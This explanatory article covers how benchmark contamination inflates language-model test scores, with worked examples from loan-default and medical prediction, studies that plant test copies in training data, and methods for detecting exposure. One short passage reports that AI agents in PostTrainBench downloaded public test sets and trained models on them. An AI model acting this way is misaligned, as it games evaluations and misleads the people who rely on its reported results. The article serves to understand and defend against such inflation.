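# Benchmark contamination and the validity of language-model tests in credit scoring and medical diagnosis

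## What does a test score promise a lender or a hospital, and how does contamination break the promise?

Credit scoring and medical diagnosis both use a description of a person to estimate something nobody has yet observed. A lender wants to know the probability that a loan will default, given the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) follows the customary setup, with two possible outcomes and two standard models, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of the applicant and turns the sum into a probability. XGBoost, which lenders use widely, combines many small decision trees. Medicine has similar models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such work, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that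 a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Clinicians use the estimates to decide whether to refer a patient, order more tests or start treatment.

Researchers now put the same tasks to large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to continue a passage. These models can answer questions about a loan application or a case history written out in words. Researchers usually compare them with each other and with older methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. Many benchmarks have been on the web for years. If a model's training data include the test cases, which researchers call contamination, the model may answer some of them from memory, and its score no longer measures performance on unseen cases.

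### What a held-out test estimates

An analyst who wants to know how a model will do next year cannot wait for next year's outcomes. The usual substitute is to set some past cases aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-out cases with what happened. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out why this works. For a model f and n held-out cases, each with features xᵢ and a true outcome yᵢ, the measured error is

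R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for a gap between prediction and outcome. The lender cares about a different quantity, the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over new cases from the same population. The first number is a sound estimate of the second if the held-out cases are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from that one population, and if there are enough of them for the average to settle down. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker conditions can do. Some dependence between model and test data is tolerable, at the price of wider error margins.

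Collins and colleagues similarly ask that no patient appear in both the training and evaluation data, and that the evaluation data represent the people for whom the hospital will use the model.

Contamination breaks the independence condition. With logistic regression, a bank can check that condition because its own analysts chose the rows used to fit the model. With a language model, the developer chose most of the training data beforehand, and the bank usually cannot inspect it. Even if the bank splits a public loan table correctly, it may still test the model on rows that were in the training data.

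### AUC, calibration and baselines

Suppose a lender looks back at five applicants, two of whom defaulted. The third column of the table gives a model's probabilities of default, and the last two columns give altered versions of them, explained below.

| Applicant | Outcome | Probability of default | Divided by 100 | With C's record recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.75 |
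| B | repaid | 0.55 | 0.0055 | 0.55 |
| C | defaulted | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0.90 |
| D | repaid | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| E | repaid | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Expected defaults | 2 actual | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.50 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a defaulter, above a random negative one, here a repayer. If a model ranks five borrowers from riskiest to safest as A, B, C, D, E, and only A and C default, there are six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The model ranks A above all three repayers and C above D and E but below B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

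AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC would not change, but following the model would steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery. The division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, the original probabilities add up to two expected defaults, and two of the five applicants did default, though five people are far too few to judge calibration properly. After the division, the probabilities add up to 0.02, and a lender that used them to set interest rates would charge almost nothing for risk.

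A score also needs a baseline, a simple method to compare it with. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. For these five applicants, it predicts repayment every time and is right three times out of five. If the lender treats any probability above one half as a predicted default, the model is also right three times out of five, because it wrongly flags B and misses C. So a model can have an AUC of 0.83 and still be no more accurate than a rule that ignores the applicant.

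This problem also occurs in real evaluations. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model that its developers had further trained on about four million tables. On a stroke-prediction dataset, the model reached 94.9% accuracy, the same as always predicting the most common class. On a table of bank loans, it reached 87.7%, while always predicting the most common class reached 91.9%. The model failed to beat this baseline on 65 of 165 datasets, and none of the five earlier papers that Gorla and Puduppully surveyed had reported the comparison. The baseline is a low bar, and a lender would normally want to see the model beat logistic regression or boosted trees as well.

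The last column shows the effect of one recalled case. Suppose C's record, with its outcome, was in the training data, and the model now gives C a 0.90 probability of default. The model then ranks all six pairs correctly, so the AUC rises to 1, and accuracy rises from three in five to four in five. But the model would treat a sixth applicant exactly as before. Inflation is the gap between the score on the test and the score on comparable unseen cases.

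### What counts as contamination

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅, meaning that the training set and the test set share at least one element. It distinguishes overlap in only the text of the test cases from overlap that also includes the labels. For a credit dataset, an example of the first is a web page that lists the applicants' features, and an example of the second is a page that also shows whether each applicant defaulted.

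Researchers disagree about whether overlap that leaves the score unchanged counts as contamination. The survey cites work by Dekoninck and colleagues that does not call it contamination. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, do, because they see the main harm as losing the guarantee that the cases were unseen. Their usage suits a lender better, because a lender sees only the score it got and cannot tell what the score would have been without the overlap. For example, Silvestri and colleagues found signs that five of the six models in their registry had been exposed to the widely used table of credit-card defaults, though by a lenient criterion (answering questions about the table better than random guessing). On the same table, Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, got an AUC of 0.72 from a language model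 and 0.79 from a random forest, another method built from decision trees. The language model's score is hardly suspicious, but it might still have been lower on applicants the model had never seen.

Memorisation is narrower than contamination and means the ability to reproduce specific training text or table rows. A model that can recite a table has almost certainly trained on it, but a model can be contaminated without being able to recite the table. Silvestri and colleagues point out that partial familiarity with a table may be enough to influence an answer, even when the model cannot reproduce any row word for word.

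Input leakage occurs when the fields a model receives give away the outcome. People often confuse it with contamination because both inflate scores. A loan table might include the sum recovered from the borrower after default, or a dataset for forecasting whether clinical trials will finish might include the final enrolment count. Gorla and Puduppully describe a related shortcut in share-price tasks, where the model must predict the range of the closing price and its inputs include the adjusted closing price, usually almost the same number. Logistic regression can exploit such a field as easily as a language model can, so leakage raises the baseline's score too, and testing on new cases does not help unless the field is removed. Contamination raises scores only for models that had the test cases in their training data. The share-price tasks had both faults, since the training data also contained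 the exact closing prices.

Users want a model to have some of the knowledge it gains in training. It may have learned from textbooks that low blood pressure with a raised lactate level points towards sepsis, or from financial writing that long loans are riskier than short ones. Cheng and colleagues do not count understanding of language or prior understanding of the task as contamination. A workable way to tell such knowledge from recall is to ask whether it would help with a new patient or applicant. Knowing that long loans are riskier helps a lender assess a new applicant, but recalling one borrower's outcome from an old public table does not.

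Some cases are hard to classify by this distinction. One task in Gorla and Puduppully's set asks for the day of the week of an exercise session, given its date. They found none of the test rows in Tabula-8B's training data, but for one sampled date they found 844 unrelated records that paired it with the right weekday, and they count this as task-level leakage. Yet a model that has learned the weekday for a date can also answer correctly for a new session on that date. The high score misleads only someone who takes it as evidence that the model reasons over tables, which is the claim they were examining.

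### How lenders and hospitals would use a language model

In the simplest use, direct prediction, the user gives the model one case as text and takes its answer as the forecast or diagnosis. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a GPT model to "act as a borrower with the following credit profile" and predict repayment of a loan from LendingClub, an American online lender. With that simple prompt the AUC was 0.505, about chance, against 0.643 for XGBoost. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67 for three small open models given no worked examples, and 0.73 for boosted trees. *REACT-LLM* (2025) prompted six models on seven tasks, including predicting death in hospital, from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

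Overlap does the most obvious damage here, because the case in the prompt may also be in the training data. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested for this by removing every row of one class from the examples in the prompt, then asking for predictions on the removed rows. A method that learns only from the examples cannot predict the missing class, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. The language model, however, recovered the original labels of a breast-cancer dataset almost perfectly. The paper treats this as direct evidence of memorisation, but if the prompt named the features and classes in words, general knowledge of what malignant cells look like could also explain part of the result.

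In fine-tuning, the lender or hospital continues training an existing model on local data. *LendNova* (2026) describes a credit model of this sort whose AUC was 3.63% below an industry baseline. The test data can then overlap with the developer's original training data or with the local data. Gorla and Puduppully found a complete overlap for Tabula-8B on a dataset about women's participation in the labour force. All 753 test rows, including their labels, were in the tables used for the extra training, and the model's accuracy was 99.6%. Private hospital records are much less likely to have reached the developer, but a hospital can create an overlap itself if it puts one patient's first admission in the fine-tuning set and the second in the test set.

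In the third use, the language model writes code that fits a conventional model, and the conventional model makes the predictions about patients or applicants. Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, asked eight language models to write programs that predict gestational age and preterm birth from molecular data. They ran the programs and compared the results with those of human teams in earlier public competitions. For the age of the placenta, the best program had a typical error of 1.12 weeks, compared with 1.24 for the winning team. On the other three tasks, the best programs scored close to the median team.

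When a language model writes code that fits a ridge regression from scratch on another computer, memorised rows of data are of little use to the regression, but memorised advice about the task can still help. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests code-writing systems on public competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, lists task descriptions, recipes for constructing features, discussions of leakage and whole solutions as material that may have been in the underlying models' training data. Ma and Ji (2025), in *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, reduced that risk by choosing six Kaggle tasks published no earlier than the models' stated training cutoff, the date after which little or no data entered their training. Most of the programs that their 33 students obtained from the models still ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of human entrants.

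Other checks also suggest that copying is not the main explanation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's programs with 1,350 real solutions to 30 competitions and found the similarity expected of independent work. Comparing code is a limited test, since a borrowed idea can look quite different once rewritten. In *LLM-FE* (2025), features written by a language model modestly improved XGBoost's performance even on datasets confirmed to be absent from the language model's training data.

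Agents that can fetch their own data may train a model directly on the test set. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to improve other language models, an audit flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Most often, the agent had downloaded the public test set and trained the model on it. A bank that lets an agent build its loan-default model would need to keep the agent from accessing the test outcomes.

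### Validity

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a tradition in educational testing that treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the score itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M(F) on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, must imply the inference I. A score of 0.80, for example, is valid for a decision only if it supports the inference the decision depends on.

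Different decisions require different inferences from a test score. A bank choosing between two models needs to know which will rank its own future applicants better. A bank setting interest rates needs probabilities that match the default rates it will see. A hospital deciding whether to replace its present method needs to know whether the new one will lead to better decisions for its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues insist that good discrimination and calibration are not enough for this, because neither accounts for the consequences of false positives and false negatives. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for a decision also include fairness across subgroups and no harmful side effects in the wider system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold and makes the institution that deploys the model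 responsible for justifying local applicability.

Contamination may change how language models rank as well as how they score. In image recognition, rankings survived a similar problem with ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. When Recht and colleagues collected a new version of the test, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. But everyone who worked on ImageNet had access to the same data, whereas language models differ in what they trained on and in how much of it they can exploit. Silvestri and colleagues found that signs of exposure generally grew stronger with model size. On a contaminated loan table, the larger of two models could therefore score higher even if the two would do equally well on the bank's next thousand applicants.

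## How do test cases get into training data, and how much can they raise a score?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, public code and other text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller collection of worked questions and answers to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Test cases can enter at either stage, usually by accident.

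### Routes into the training data

Many public loan and patient tables are files on data-science sites or on GitHub, where programmers share code, and developers collect such sites in bulk. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024), which introduced Tabula-8B, started from 627 million tables taken from GitHub and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters cut these to about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows. For each table, a program chose one column to predict, wrote out the other columns as sentences such as "The precipitation is 1.0", and added a question about the chosen column and its answer. If the program picked the column of a loan table that shows who defaulted, the model could train on applicants and their outcomes in nearly the form a tester would later use.

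Developers of other models often try to keep raw data files out of the training data, but tables can still get in through notebooks, documents in which analysts mix code, comments and results. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the training data of a family of code-writing models. The developers filtered out files of more than 100,000 lines as probable data or generated code, but they included 4.6 million notebooks with their printed output, and an analyst who opens a table usually prints its first few rows. Another 580,000 notebooks came from Kaggle without output. For the 8.6% of these whose datasets they could download, the developers inserted the column names and four sample rows. Four rows are a tiny part of a table with thousands of borrowers, but a popular table appears in many notebooks, so its first rows may occur many times in the training data while most of its rows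 never occur.

Questions written in words spread more easily than tables. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks to repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Students also post exam questions and answers on revision sites. A developer who blocks the original page therefore does little about the copies. Research papers add more copies when they quote test items. For example, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) prints a problem and its solution from MBPP, a test of short Python programs, to illustrate contamination.

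In post-training, developers often turn existing question sets into training examples, and test questions can slip in. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

Language models now write some of the training data for other models. A model that was trained on a test can reproduce its questions in new wording when it writes training examples. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that benchmarks with restricted access can leak this way too. The usual filters look for shared strings of text, so they miss reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for examples that pose the same problem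 as a test question in different words. They found such duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Many MBPP problems are stock exercises, such as flattening a nested list, so some of these duplicates probably did not come from the test, though they may help a model just as much.

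Estimates of how much of a benchmark has leaked into training data vary widely. Al-Lawati and colleagues collect several, including more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3 and more than 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for Llama 2. The figures depend heavily on the rule for counting a match. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) counted a test sentence as leaked if a single matching run of text covered more than 70% of it, and found that about 10% of its translation test sentences were already in public training data.

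### How overlap changes a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of the test cases. If its accuracy is a on unseen cases and m on seen ones, then

score = (1 − c)a + cm.

Suppose 30% of the test cases were in the training data (c = 0.3), and a model gets 95% of those right (m = 0.95) but only 70% of new cases (a = 0.70). Its score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.775, which overstates its accuracy on new cases by c(m − a) = 0.075. A hospital relying on that score would expect 22.5 errors per hundred new patients but get 30.

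The formula holds only if the seen cases are otherwise as hard as the unseen ones. Widely copied questions may well be easier, in which case part of the gap between m and a does not come from exposure. The right comparison is with the accuracy the same model would have had on the same cases without seeing them, but nobody can observe that in a finished commercial model. Outsiders also rarely know c, although they can run some tests for exposure. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), which simulates tests with the same 30% share, proposes that developers add known test items to the training data to estimate the effect of exposure.

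The formula also treats *a* as fixed, but training on some test cases can change accuracy on the others. And it applies to accuracy, which averages over cases, while AUC averages over pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model has seen 30% of the defaulters and 30% of the repayers, then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs contain two unseen cases, and the other 51% contain at least one seen case. A modest overlap can therefore affect most of the pairs, although the model may still misorder a pair if it recalls only one of the two cases.

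Above all, m depends on how the model was exposed. Researchers have measured it by putting test cases into training data themselves.

### Experiments with planted test cases

Each time a model trains on a passage, its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) change to make that passage slightly more probable. Training on other text partly undoes this change, but further copies of the passage reinforce it. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a passage, probably because they have more parameters in which to store its details.

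In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models. They varied the number of copies between groups of questions and left 10,000 questions out. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing efficiently. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

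| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

With these numbers, the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points from four copies and 13 points from 144 copies when the largest model has seen 30% of the test. The larger models in the table also had more training data, which weakens the effect of each copy. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

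Kocyigit and colleagues also found that contamination raised scores more in larger models, in their case for translation. They planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences with their translations in the training data and scored the models with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose by up to 30 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and up to about 9 for one with 1 billion. Planting only the sentences or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects. If this carries over to credit data, a web page that lists applicants without their outcomes would raise scores much less than one that lists both.

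These multiple-choice tests only require the model to prefer one short answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination in tests where the model must write out a solution. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost no problems, like the uncontaminated models. With around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum. This gain was pure recall, since accuracy fell back to that of uncontaminated models when the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems.

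A model reciting a long memorised solution has many chances to make a mistake. If its probability of continuing correctly were a constant 0.99 per token, it would complete 100 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 400 tokens with probability of only about 0.02. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token) roughly follows E + At^(−α), so in practice the probability usually rises through the solution. With enough copies of the solution in the training data, E falls almost to zero and α exceeds 1, and the model can then recite a solution of any length with roughly the same chance of success.

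The score also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. In the largest model trained with 316 copies of the test data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and almost to zero on solutions of about 400 tokens. At 1,000 copies, the same change could cut the overall score by a factor of 40. A higher temperature does little to reduce the effect of contamination on direct prediction in credit or diagnosis, because the answer is often a single word or letter.

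When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models for up to 16 times longer on fresh text, test loss fell for lightly contaminated models but rose for heavily contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the copies of the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems also lowered test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those trained on more. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the heavily contaminated models some mathematics while overwriting the answers they had memorised.

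Post-training needs far fewer copies to raise a score, since it comes late and uses less data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On one mathematics competition the score rose from 21.7% to 40%, while on another it did not change. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so an extra ten points can come from contamination or from clean training, and a bank cannot tell which from the score alone.

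*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses tasks that a model can answer better than chance only if it was trained on the answers. Each of the 2,048 task families is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, and the model picks the value from four candidates. A private list determines which one is right, so a model that was not trained on the list scores 25%. Singh fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B by training adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. For each model and type of task, one adapter was trained on the answers to half the tasks and a second on the answers to the other half, so every task served as its own control. Each answer appeared in the training data 64 times, 32 in each of two formats.

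| Model and task | Unseen | Seen | Gain in points | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.5 |

If Gemma recalled some of the query answers and guessed the rest, its score of 35.7% means it recalled about one in seven. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference. Renaming the columns or fields reduced two of the four gains, but all four stayed above zero (see the last column). Singh applied the adapters at well under full strength and used a much higher temperature for Gemma's queries than for the other tasks. The gains are good evidence that exposure raises scores, but they can't be used to predict the size of the effect in an ordinary model or to tell which of the two models is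 more susceptible.

Rewording eliminated the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but barely changed it in Singh's. The models differed greatly in size and the training came at different stages, but the most likely reason is that the models had to memorize different kinds of material. A short link between a key and a value can survive rewording of the text around it more easily than a long solution can. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found a similar split within one set of models. Pre-training on reworded MMLU questions did not help their models answer the originals, but pre-training on reworded biographies did let them recover the personal facts. In the larger model, heavily repeated rewordings worked better than exact copies when the prompt gave only the person's name.

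Exposure can also help with test cases the model has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, together with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. It stayed flat on a related set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four reworded copies of each question into 10,000 ordinary examples, and three models gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half. In the formula, a has risen along with m. An evaluator who finds the leaked questions and scores the model only on the rest would miss this inflation. The effect varies by benchmark. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and by only 2.4 on the unseen half.

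### When exposure leaves the score unchanged

Training on a test case may not raise a model's score. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, including a single copy of the MATH benchmark in the training data made the reference solutions measurably more probable, but the models still could not produce them. Kocyigit and colleagues planted up to 100 copies of test sentences in Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, languages they had kept out of the rest of the training data, and BLEU, a measure of translation quality, stayed below 2. A model seems to need some ability in the subject or language before it can benefit from training on test cases.

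Exposure to test questions can even lower a score. Wei and colleagues added questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to the training data in multiple-choice form, then asked their models to fill in the blank instead. The models did worse on these questions than on ones they had never seen. In the Tabula-8B paper, too, accuracy was lower on average for test tables that might have been in the training data than for those that were not. But these were different tables, and the possibly exposed ones may have been harder. The average also obscures individual cases such as the labour-force dataset, where the overlap was complete and the score was near-perfect.

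Forgetting is the best-documented reason exposure may not matter. Bordt and colleagues put all the copies of the test questions in one early stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training. After 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. In a second experiment, they resumed the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Olmo team, and inserted four copies of four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

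Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update. If γᵢ is the step size at update i and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an adjustment made at step s that survives directly to step t is

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ).

With a learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, about 5% of a training update's original contribution to the model's weights is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments. From the published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

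However, a model needs new text to forget test questions. When Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained on the same 100 million tokens, the model kept part of its advantage on the planted questions. Wei and colleagues found no memorisation in the final model when they planted material only in the first quarter of training, and the most when they planted it in the last quarter. Bordt and Kocyigit both found that copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect. This is worrying because popular datasets keep reappearing across the web and developers shuffle their data, which spreads the copies out. Questions that enter in post-training are followed by little new text, so the model is less likely to forget them.

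Bordt and colleagues also warn that unique strings and identifying information may not fade from a model's memory as benchmark questions do, and a row in a loan table is more like those than like a common-sense question. The closest example of planted data is Wei and colleagues' set of artificial biographies, each with nine attributes such as birthplace, university and email address. After 16 copies, their model with 8 billion parameters could pick out a missing detail almost every time given the rest of the biography, but much less often given only the name. Predicting a borrower's outcome from the other columns is very similar. An anonymised loan table has no names, but an unusual combination of income, debt and loan amount could identify a row just as well.

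## Can an outsider tell whether a model was trained on a test set?

Researchers who plant test cases know exactly what their models trained on, but a bank or hospital choosing a commercial model has only the model and whatever the developer discloses about its training data. Cheng and colleagues sort detection methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the training data or the model's internal workings, gray-box methods need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and black-box methods need only its answers. Customers of a hosted model usually get only the answers, which limits them to black-box methods.

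### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of web text and other public training data and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and computed the share that appeared in the indexed text. They labelled an item clean if the share was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had more than trivial overlap, and most of the matching questions appeared together with the correct answer.

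The 40% that Xu and colleagues report for SQuAD, a reading test, may show only that the web text includes Wikipedia. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question about it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives SQuAD as an example of this kind of false positive.

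Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders sometimes search the web for the test questions instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks and found between 1% and 47% of the questions online, depending on the benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, models were generally much more accurate on the questions found online, but on MMLU their accuracy differed little.

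Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six questions out of nine. They also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about four points, but they calculated this by multiplying the accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect directly.

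If a web search finds a test question, the developer could have collected it but may not have. If the search finds nothing, the question may still have been in licensed or private data, on a page that has since disappeared, or online in different words.

Developers can search their own data, but customers then have to trust the result. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how OpenAI reported no contamination for GPT-4 on a set of Codeforces programming problems. Others later found that GPT-4 solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

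### Asking the model to recite

Anyone who can prompt a model can give it the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. They can also ask for the next row of a table, for an exam question given only its answer options, or for the name of a clinical trial given its description. If the model reproduces a long passage with arbitrary details, such as an invented patient's exact laboratory values, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. A short or predictable continuation is much weaker evidence, because a model can often guess it.

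A model's failure to recite a test is weak evidence that the test was not in its training data. Oren and colleagues point out that recitation checks only work when memorisation is strong enough to show up in the model's output. The provider of a hosted model may also block long quotations.

Some benchmark makers put a unique code, called a canary string, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If a finished model can produce the code, some text containing it must have stayed in the training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this depends on the developer's cooperation, since a developer who wants a higher score can ignore the code.

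A model that can recite the code did not necessarily train on the test questions. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the code from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. But the code also appears in articles about AI testing, and Google removes text that contains benchmark questions rather than text that contains the code, so a Google model may be able to reproduce the code without having seen the questions. A model that can't reproduce the code may still have trained on copies of the questions posted without it.

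*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches the same 28-character code to its public files and to a set of unpublished questions. If a model can reproduce the code and its developers never had access to the public files, the paper treats this as evidence that the unpublished set leaked. But it would be very hard to establish that developers never had access to files that anyone can copy. A separate code for the unpublished questions would give clearer evidence.

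Benchmark makers can also mark the wording itself. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a method for rewording the questions with a language model that slightly favours a secret set of words. A model trained on the reworded questions picks up some of this preference. The makers can then calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a preference at least this strong in a model that never saw the questions. Rewording one science test left it usable, since several Llama 3 models scored about as well on the new version as on the original. But makers have to mark a test before releasing it, so the method can't be used for the loan tables and medical exams already in use.

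### Token probabilities

Membership inference uses the fact that training makes a passage more probable, even if the model can't recite it. The difficulty is that ordinary prose is also probable, whether or not the model has seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the least probable tokens. Their reasoning is that an unseen passage usually contains a few surprising words, and that training on the passage makes those words less surprising. For a passage x, the score is

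Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probability, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

Suppose a case history has ten tokens, so the method keeps two. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the score is (−4.61 − 6.91)/2 = −5.76. If the model gives them 0.10 and 0.05, perhaps because it has already seen the unusual drug name in the passage, the score is −2.65. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the model was trained on the text. Later versions adjust the score but still need token probabilities. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, compares each token's log-probability with the average for the alternatives at that position.

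Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia pages about events. They treated pages from before 2017 as seen in training and pages from 2023 onwards as unseen. The average AUC was 0.72. Detection was easier for longer passages and larger models.

But old and new pages also differ in subject and style. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which a classifier told old pages from new ones well without using the language model at all. When Duan and colleagues compared training text with held-out text from the same collection, methods of this kind did barely better than chance. So the score for a single exam question, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether the model trained on it.

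### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues use token probabilities in a cleverer way, to check whether a model favours the published order of a benchmark's questions. Suppose a benchmark has five questions whose order has no meaning. They can be arranged in 120 ways, so a model that never saw the file should have only a 1 in 120 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. A model that trained on the file has learned which question follows which, so it is more likely to favour that order.

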